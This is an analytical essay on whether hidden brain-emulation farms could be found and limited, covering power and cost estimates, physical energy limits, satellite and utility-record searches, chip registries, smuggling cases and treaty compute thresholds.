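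Recent history supports the assumption that power and cost fall together, which may look like the weakest one here. Epoch AI's overview of AI chips finds that the watts per dollar spent on them have stayed roughly flat. Even without this assumption, a real-time emulation that earns $200 an hour must draw less than 2.5 MW to make a profit. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, running at 2.5 MW costs $200 an hour in electricity alone, even if the chips are free.

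Other assumptions change the answer more. A covert owner would probably buy chips, which costs about $16,000 an hour, and might run the emulations at five times human speed. An owner who can copy workers also has reason to choose unusually valuable ones over average ones. Owners who want emulations for something other than labour only need to stay within their budget, even if emulation costs more than a human wage.

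| Owner's situation | How far the cost must fall | Power of one emulation by then |
|---|---|---|
| Rents chips, sells work at $200 an hour | 200-fold | 130 kW |
| Owns chips, sells work at $200 an hour | 80-fold | 325 kW |
| Owns chips, runs at five times human speed | 16-fold | 1.6 MW |
| Rents chips, sells a top specialist's work at $2,000 an hour | 20-fold | 1.3 MW |
| Owns chips, spends $10 million a year to keep one person running | 14-fold | 1.9 MW |
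| Owns chips, spends $1 million a year on the same | 140-fold | 190 kW |

All of these sites fall below 10 MW, so the ordering holds up well except for owners with very large budgets. A billionaire willing to spend over $100 million a year on survival, or a government that wanted secrets from one particular person, could afford a copy while its site was still large enough to detect.

Competition from AI is a bigger problem for the labour farm than the cost of its hardware. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price of AI output at a fixed level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, though the fall varied by task. At that rate the price halves in under seven months, compared with 1.7 years for the hardware. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates the contribution of better algorithms by dividing the fall in the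 price of open models by the fall in hardware prices. The same calculation for a tenfold fall in 23 months gives a gain of about 2.2 times a year beyond hardware. An emulation would miss most of that gain because it has to reproduce one particular brain, so its designers can't substitute a more efficient one.

An emulation gets more expensive every year relative to AI that does the same work. Hanson's argument that wages fall towards hardware costs would still apply, but the cheapest worker would be an AI model, so wages would fall too low to cover the cost of running a hidden copy. The $200 comparison makes sense only for work that customers insist a human mind must do, or work that depends on what one person knows. That market is small, and a hidden copy would struggle to advertise in it because customers who pay extra for a human mind would want to know whose it was.

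### The least power that physics allows

Hardware can't improve for ever, because Landauer's principle applies to chips as well as brains. The minimum energy for erasing a bit is *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the temperature, or 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. A machine that performs *R* operations per second and erases *b* bits in each needs at least

$$P = R \times b \times kT\ln 2$$

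An operation that turns two 32-bit numbers into one must discard at least 32 bits. Conventional circuits also discard their intermediate results, and a 32-bit multiplication uses about a thousand one-bit adders. An estimate of 100 to 1,000 bits discarded per operation is reasonable and may be low.

| Operations per second | Least power at 100 bits per operation | Least power at 1,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
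| 10^19 | 3 watts | 30 watts |
| 10^22 | 3 kW | 30 kW |
| 10^25 | 3 MW | 30 MW |

Landauer's limit does not matter for hiding an emulation with five compartments per neuron, even if the program updates every synapse at every step. An H100's general-purpose cores use about 10^-11 joules per operation, over three million times the minimum if each operation erases 1,000 bits. Closing that gap would take 22 halvings of energy per operation, or more than 40 years at two years each. Even at 10^22 FLOP/s, the rate for the detailed electrical model, the limit would allow a site to use little enough power to pass as a small workshop.

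At 10^25 FLOP/s, the 2008 estimate for chemical concentrations with fast updates, the floor is between 3 and 30 MW, so an emulation at that level on conventional logic might never be easy to hide. The practical floor would be higher, because thermal noise can flip a switch that uses very little energy. The chance of an accidental flip is roughly *e* to the power of −*E*/*kT*, where *E* is the energy used. Keeping errors to one in a million takes about 14 *kT*, 20 times Landauer's minimum, which would raise the floor to between 60 and 600 MW. Chilling the chips wouldn't help, since a refrigerator uses at least as much energy to pump the heat out as the lower temperature saves.

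These conclusions depend on 10^25 FLOP/s being the right requirement. If most of the chemistry needs updating only once a second, the requirement drops towards 10^21 FLOP/s and the power floor to between 0.3 and 3 kilowatts. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, objects that assuming a number of operations for a brain and then calculating the energy "will give you any answer you want". This is a fair objection to every row of the table. Even so, the limit means that better chips won't necessarily make emulation at every level of detail easy to conceal.

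Reversible computing could get around the limit, because Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing information, not for computing with it. A reversible circuit keeps enough information to run backwards from its output to its input. It computes a result, copies it out, then runs the calculation in reverse to return its scratch memory to a blank state without erasing anything. The minimum then applies only to the bits the machine eventually discards. This takes extra circuits to hold intermediate results and roughly twice as many steps. Friction-like energy losses in each step also grow with speed, so an efficient reversible machine has to run slowly and make up for it with more hardware. A covert owner might accept that trade, since hardware that uses little power and stays cool is easier to hide. But commercial AI chips don't work this way, and a molecular-level emulation would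 need an enormous number of reversible chips.

### Smaller minds, slower chips and better searches

The dates above assume that the computation stays fixed while hardware improves. Distillation could shrink the computation itself by training a smaller neural network, the student, to imitate a running emulation, the teacher. The teacher's speech and behavior alone would provide very little training data. Engineers would do better to train a student for each brain region on the signals that enter and leave it. At one signal per neuron per second, an hour of the teacher's activity contains about 3 × 10^14 signals. Engineers could then replace the regions one at a time and check that the rest of the brain behaves as before.

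Distillation probably works best over short periods. A student that predicts the next few seconds of activity may still drift from the original over a year as small learning errors build up. Training it on long periods requires running the teacher for just as long, which costs about $350 million a year, and the teacher would have to live through all of it. Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for matching a brain's abilities suggests there may be room for large savings, because the five-compartment model needs at least 300 times as much. But that estimate covers general ability, not one person's memories, which the student also has to store.

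AI models shrink quickly. Epoch AI's review of 2025 found that open models running on a consumer graphics card match leading systems within about a year. This is limited evidence that emulated minds could shrink as quickly, because a small AI model only has to match a larger one's test scores, by any method that works, while a distilled emulation has to remain the same person.

If distillation cut the footprint tenfold, it would bring every date forward by 3.3 halvings, or about nine years on the 2.75-year halving trend. A hundredfold cut would bring them forward by about 18 years. The owner would need the full-sized teacher only once, so searchers would have to find that site during the training run. Afterwards, every copy could be small. A student that produces the same outputs through a different internal process would be a simulation, so a law that limited only emulations might not cover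 it.

There are signs that chip progress is slowing, which would delay these dates. Sandberg's 2016 essay quotes a halving time of 1.57 years for energy per operation (Koomey's law), but recent measurements range from two to three years. According to Epoch AI's overview, chipmakers have also already captured most of the gain from shorter number formats. If the halving time is 2.75 years until 2030 and five years after that, one emulation's power draw would fall to 1 MW in about 2039 instead of 2035, and to 100 kW in about 2056 instead of 2044.

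Shortages of HBM could delay covert owners too. Epoch AI reports that AI chips consumed over 90% of all HBM made in 2025 and that prices spiked in early 2026. An owner with enough money could still outbid the AI companies, and the shortage would end when factories caught up.

Searchers will also improve, but to keep finding single emulations they would have to lower their detection threshold as fast as new hardware lowers an emulation's power use, from 10 MW now to 1 MW by about 2035. Cheaper satellites and drones would help mainly by taking pictures more often, which could reveal deliveries or construction. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether new or combined methods can find smaller sites, or whether there is a size below which no method works.

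As emulations need less power, a covert farm can be smaller, and there are more legitimate data centres that look like it. An estimated 335–1,325 data centres are above 10 MW, while 10,000–30,000 are above 100 kW, which is about 1.6 times as many for each halving in size. If an emulation's power halves every 2.75 years, searchers have to cut their false-alarm rate by about 16% a year just to keep the number of wasted inspections from growing. Better software could plausibly sustain that for a decade or so, and it would remove the bottleneck of human analysts.

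Matching records looks more promising than better imagery. An AI system could compare every building's electricity use with its tax returns, permits and declared business, and flag a storage warehouse that draws 130 kilowatts day and night. If a country has a million customers with loads of that size and the system can explain all but 0.1% of them, inspectors would have a manageable 1,000 visits to make, but if it leaves 1% unexplained, they would have 10,000. Like any search of utility records, this would work only within a government's own country.

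Owners could also truthfully declare their hardware to avoid suspicion from detection software. A single rack of 72 recent AI chips already draws over 100 kilowatts, and many ordinary firms may own one by the time an emulation fits on it. The software would have no reason to flag a small company that reports an AI server, pays its bills and files its taxes.

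## Tracking chips when sites cannot be found

A search for covert farms finds nothing suspicious about a firm that declares its AI server and files its taxes. A chip registry records each chip's owner and location from the factory onward, so inspectors can start with a list of chips and ask to see them. To hide a farm, its owner has to obtain unlisted chips or lie about listed ones.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect this method to stay useful longer than searching for buildings. If every new chip enters the registry and stays there, inspectors have to search for hidden sites only once, when the rules begin, because no later chip can reach one.

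### Why inspectors could follow every chip

Very few companies can make the hardware. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reports that fewer than 20 factories make leading AI chips.

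Koopmanschap and Barten propose that inspectors track each chip through fabrication, testing, packaging and installation, refuse transfers outside the agreement by default, and stop production at any factory whose chips they can't track. As a last resort, governments could halt production altogether.

A search fails at small sites because their heat and power look like everyone else's. A registry has no such problem, since inspectors can check one chip as easily as 20,000. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore call the method in principle independent of site size. That seems right about the method but too generous about its errors. If a share *ε* of *N* chips goes missing and one emulation needs *k* of them, the missing chips could run

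$$\frac{\varepsilon N}{k}$$

emulations. With 50 million H100-equivalents in the world, a loss of 1% would supply 25 minds at 20,000 each. If better software cut the requirement tenfold, the same loss would supply 250. A registry therefore gets worse gradually as emulations shrink, whereas a satellite search more or less stops working at 10 MW.

### Checking the list

Under the simplest plan in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, countries report where their AI chips are, and inspectors visit and look for a random sample of them. The plan needs no new technology, and a registry could start within a year. If a share *f* of the listed chips is missing and inspectors check *n* at random, the chance that they notice is

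$$1-(1-f)^n$$

An owner who removes 20,000 of a site's 100,000 chips would fail a round of 20 random checks 99% of the time. Taking 1% of the chips from each of many sites is safer for the owner, but 300 random checks would still expose it 95% of the time. Legitimate losses are harder to deal with, because chips break and firms scrap them. An owner could buy chips written off as scrap, so the registry would have to track each chip until it is destroyed.

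Chips could also report their own location. A server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. A chip that answers within one millisecond is at most 100 kilometres away, because the signal has to go there and back. But anyone who extracts the key can have another machine answer in the chip's place. H100s already contain such a key, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* doubts that it would survive an attack by a capable government, and estimates that chips with better security are at least two years away.

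This kind of check suits export controls, where the question is whether a chip has left Malaysia for China. It would do little against an owner who moves chips to a warehouse across town, so enforcing a limit on emulations would still depend on people visiting sites and counting chips.

### How many minds the untraced chips could run

No chip registry exists yet, and the nearest substitute is Epoch AI's estimate of who owns the world's AI chips. Of the 20.2 million chips in that estimate, 4.5 million have no named owner: 1.12 million in China and 3.36 million held by everyone else. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further tracing to leave about a million without a named owner.

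These are H100-equivalents, not physical chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, so the total must be in the same unit. The difference matters because a newer chip counts as several H100-equivalents. The unit also roughly tracks memory, which is what an emulation mostly needs. Nvidia's B200, for example, counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents and has about 2.4 times as much memory as an H100.

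The total is also a year old. If the stock grew 2.6 times during 2026, the rate Epoch AI reported in November, it is now about 50 million. The LessWrong memo forecast 40 million. The table assumes 50 million and the same untraced shares as a year earlier. It uses three estimates of what one emulation needs: 10,000 chips, 20,000 chips, and 56,000 if nobody can prune the synapses.

| Untraced hardware | H100-equivalents | Minds at 10,000 | Minds at 20,000 | Minds at 56,000 |
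|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left after further tracing, end of 2025 | 1 million | 100 | 50 | 18 |
| Without a named owner, end of 2025 | 4.5 million | 450 | 225 | 80 |
| Left after further tracing, end of 2026 | 2.5 million | 250 | 125 | 45 |
| Without a named owner, end of 2026 | 11 million | 1,100 | 550 | 196 |

Most of the hardware without a named owner is not hidden. It belongs largely to smaller cloud companies and national AI projects, and some of it to firms such as Tesla, which disclosed 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2025. The larger figures are therefore very loose upper limits on the amount of hidden hardware.

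The smaller figures are less reliable because nobody followed individual chips to their owners. Epoch AI mostly infers ownership from revenue. For instance, analysts estimate that Microsoft accounts for about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre sales, so Epoch AI assigns Microsoft that share of the chips. A one-percentage-point error in that estimate would assign about 130,000 H100-equivalents to the wrong owners, enough for six emulations. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected a mistake that had added around a million H100-equivalents to the chips without named owners, about as many as Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain untraced.

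A known owner can also run hidden minds. If the companies with named holdings set aside 1% of their 15.7 million H100-equivalents, they could run about eight emulations in buildings inspectors already know about. To prevent this, inspectors would have to check what the chips are doing. Koopmanschap and Barten list several ways to do this: cameras, power and network measurements, and rerunning a sample of the declared work on other machines. Rerunning seems the most useful against an emulation, since an owner who declared it as a chatbot would have to produce a chatbot's answers.

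### What smuggled chips show

Exporters need a US licence to send advanced AI chips to China, so smugglers have already done much of what a farm's owner would have to do. Epoch AI estimates that they smuggled 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025. The two-year total of about 660,000 would be enough to run 33 emulations, and its 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million corresponds to 14 to 80 emulations.

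That estimate combines two methods. One adds up the chips that prosecutors and reporters say left legal channels, then scales the total up for undetected cases, which gives 530,000. The other multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by their likely sales, which gives 700,000. The similar results lend the estimate some support, but the first method assumes that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, a rate influenced by studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 Chinese online listings for controlled chips, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2024. Its researchers called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

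The table shows how many emulations the chips in some recent cases could run. Where the source doesn't give a number of chips, the table uses a price of about $18,000 per H100-equivalent, the average in the Supermicro case.

| Case | Hardware | Emulations it could run |
|---|---|---|
| Staff of the US server maker Supermicro, 2024–2025 | $2.5 billion, about 141,000 H100-equivalents | 7 |
| Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company | about 50,000 missing chips, or 111,000 H100-equivalents | 5.5 |
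| Owner of a California technology company, October 2026 | over $300 million of servers | 0.8 |
| Nine people in Taiwan, August 2026 | 130 B300 servers | 0.15 |
| Seizure at Kuala Lumpur airport, June 2026 | 72 servers, $13 million | 0.04 |

The California figure comes from the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). For Taiwan, China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that prosecutors called a senior Nvidia manager the central figure, in the first known indictment of an Nvidia employee for illegal exports. The table assumes eight chips in each of those servers. Most of these are allegations. *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) counts eleven people charged in four US cases since November 2025 and reports that two have pleaded guilty.

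Several of the cases came to light because someone compared two numbers. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at the company's sites. If a registry had listed all 136,000, ten random checks would have had a 99% chance of finding at least one missing. In the Supermicro case, US prosecutors said the company buying the servers had nowhere to store or use so many. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports a similar mismatch in trade statistics. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

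Others depended on a border check or a study of company records. Customs officers in Kuala Lumpur stopped a shipment described in its papers as computer components, according to the OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026). C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit networks, mapped the ownership behind an importer of $4.6 billion of chips, the same sum that Epoch AI gives for Megaspeed, and found Chinese universities among the buyers.

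A farm's owner would leave fewer of these clues than smugglers do. Smugglers have to cross a border and find customers, and reporters can pose as customers. The owner of a farm in Texas could buy chips from an American dealer, break no export rule, and never resell them. So a quarter is probably too high a guess for the share of secret purchases that would be discovered without a registry.

A record of chip sales would mainly need to track resales. In all four of Faisal's cases, the first buyer got the chips legally from a US supplier, and a front company or broker diverted them later, so a record of first sales would have missed the diversion. Governments have so far mostly tightened controls at borders. Fortune (2025) reported that the US asked Malaysia in 2025 to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026)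 describes a new US licence requirement for shipments to five countries, with an exemption for some companies based in the US.

Finding the smuggler also doesn't recover the chips. Epoch AI notes that smuggling schemes are easier to detect than to intercept, because one arrest can reveal years of earlier deals. By then, a covert farm would already have installed its chips.

### Monitoring limits and the size of one emulation

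A registry needs a rule about which groups of chips to inspect regularly. The strictest rule in Koopmanschap and Barten's table comes from the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would monitor any cluster above 16 H100s. The table also lists limits from *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 policy plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, a 2025 essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. Both give their limits in FLOP/s, which the table converts to H100s at 10^15 FLOP/s per chip.

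| Plan | What happens above the limit | Limit in H100s | Size of one emulation relative to the limit | Halvings until it fits under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | monitoring | 16 | 1,250 times | 10.3 |
| Miotti and colleagues | licence required | 100 | 200 times | 7.6 |
| Aguirre | licence required | 1,000 | 20 times | 4.3 |
| Miotti and colleagues | ban | 10,000 | 2 times | 1 |
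| Aguirre | ban | 100,000 | one fifth | already under |

Every plan would require at least a licence or monitoring for a cluster that can run one emulation in real time. How long these rules keep covering such a cluster depends on what they count. If they count physical chips, each new generation brings an emulation closer to the limit because it needs fewer chips. The B300 came out three years after the H100 and holds 3.6 times as much memory. At that rate, the 10.3 halvings needed to reach the limit would take about 17 years, until around 2039. If the rules count speed, a faster chip uses up more of the allowance, so better hardware helps the owner much less.

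An emulation uses its chips mainly for their memory. Its arithmetic would need only 3,000 to 9,000 H100s, so on chips with far more memory it would use 190 to 560 times the 16-chip limit, which is 7.5 to 9 halvings above it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* defines an H100-equivalent by peak 8-bit operations, which an H100 performs in matrix units that a brain model barely uses. On a chip designed without those units, an emulation might count as only 100 to 300 H100-equivalents, which is still above 16 but well below Aguirre's limit for a licence.

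A rule written for emulation would work better if it counted fast memory. An emulation that runs in real time needs 1 to 3.5 petabytes of it, and only three companies make the kind that AI chips use.

### What a registry would miss

Chips sold before the registry began are the most obvious gap. Officials would have to find millions of them through declarations, sales records and informers, and would not find them all. But those chips will not become more efficient. An emulation on H100s will still draw 26 MW in 2040, and a satellite search could probably find it. To use less power, the owner would need newer chips, which would be registered.

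The later a registry starts, therefore, the smaller the sites that must be found by other means. If power per gigabyte keeps falling as it did from the H100 to the B300, chips sold just before a 2030 start would run one emulation on about 3.5 MW, and chips sold just before a 2035 start on about 1 MW. By then a hidden stockpile would be very hard to find. Stockpiles would shrink as chips failed, however. If a tenth failed each year, a million H100-equivalents hidden in 2030 would fall to about 150,000 by 2048, around the time Schons expects a human emulation, which would be enough for seven minds.

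Hardware that the rules don't cover may matter more. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts only dedicated AI chips from five designers, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave out gaming cards and ordinary processors. An emulation could use both. An Nvidia RTX 5090 gaming card has 32 GB of fast memory and does more 32-bit arithmetic than an H100. Holding 2 petabytes would take about 62,500 of them, costing $125 million at the $2,000 list price, a fifth of the price of 20,000 H100s. The cards alone would draw 36 MW, so a search would probably find the site even if it wasn't in the registry. Linking so many cards would also be difficult. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects informers or intelligence agencies to notice anyone who gathers large numbers of consumer cards.

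Both methods miss an emulation that runs at a hundredth of human speed on 500 ordinary servers. Registering server memory wouldn't help much, because every bank and web company buys it, and the 2 petabytes the emulation would use is a tiny part of what factories sell each year.

Secret factories are a smaller worry for now because nobody could hide a plant that makes leading AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that to hold for some years. A hidden factory becomes more feasible as the required chips get simpler, but it would still be larger than the sites it supplied. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expresses less certainty about how long chip factories would remain hard to hide if very capable AI helped design another way of making chips.

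A country that refuses to join is a bigger problem, since an owner there has no need to hide. The agreement's members could stop selling chips to it, which would leave it with only what it made itself. China is the only obvious case, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 without foreign memory. Even 4% would be enough for about 30 to 40 emulations a year. If such a country allowed copying, the limit elsewhere would mainly affect where the copies were run.

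### What writers on emulation expected

Most writers on emulation have doubted that governments could enforce a limit. Hanson preferred a tax to a ban, but his warnings about secret copying apply equally to a tax, because hidden copies would not pay it. A government that controlled the chip factories could tax the hardware instead, so that hidden copies would pay through the price of their chips. But one emulation uses about 0.04% of the world's AI computing power, so AI companies would pay nearly all of this tax and would presumably fight it.

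Shulman's 2010 paper describes a self-sacrificing loyalty in groups of copies that would undermine detection methods that rely on people. If copies of the owner kept the farm's accounts and ran its software, and robots replaced broken cables, there might be nobody on site willing to talk to an inspector. Governments could use the same loyalty. Much chip smuggling depends on corruptible employees, and an inspectorate staffed by copies of one honest person would be harder to bribe, though every inspector would share any flaw in that person's judgement. Shulman thought such groups might make global coordination easier, and an honest chip registry would be a good example.

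*Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2013) argues that emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could enforce their property rights in computing time, and more likely to destabilise international politics if computing time were easy to steal. Theft would also get around a chip registry, because the stolen time would come from chips that are registered and in their declared locations. At present a thief would need 20,000 linked chips for as long as the copy ran, and their owner would notice the loss of $40,000 an hour. If an emulation ever fits in a single rack, a large cloud company might not notice the theft.
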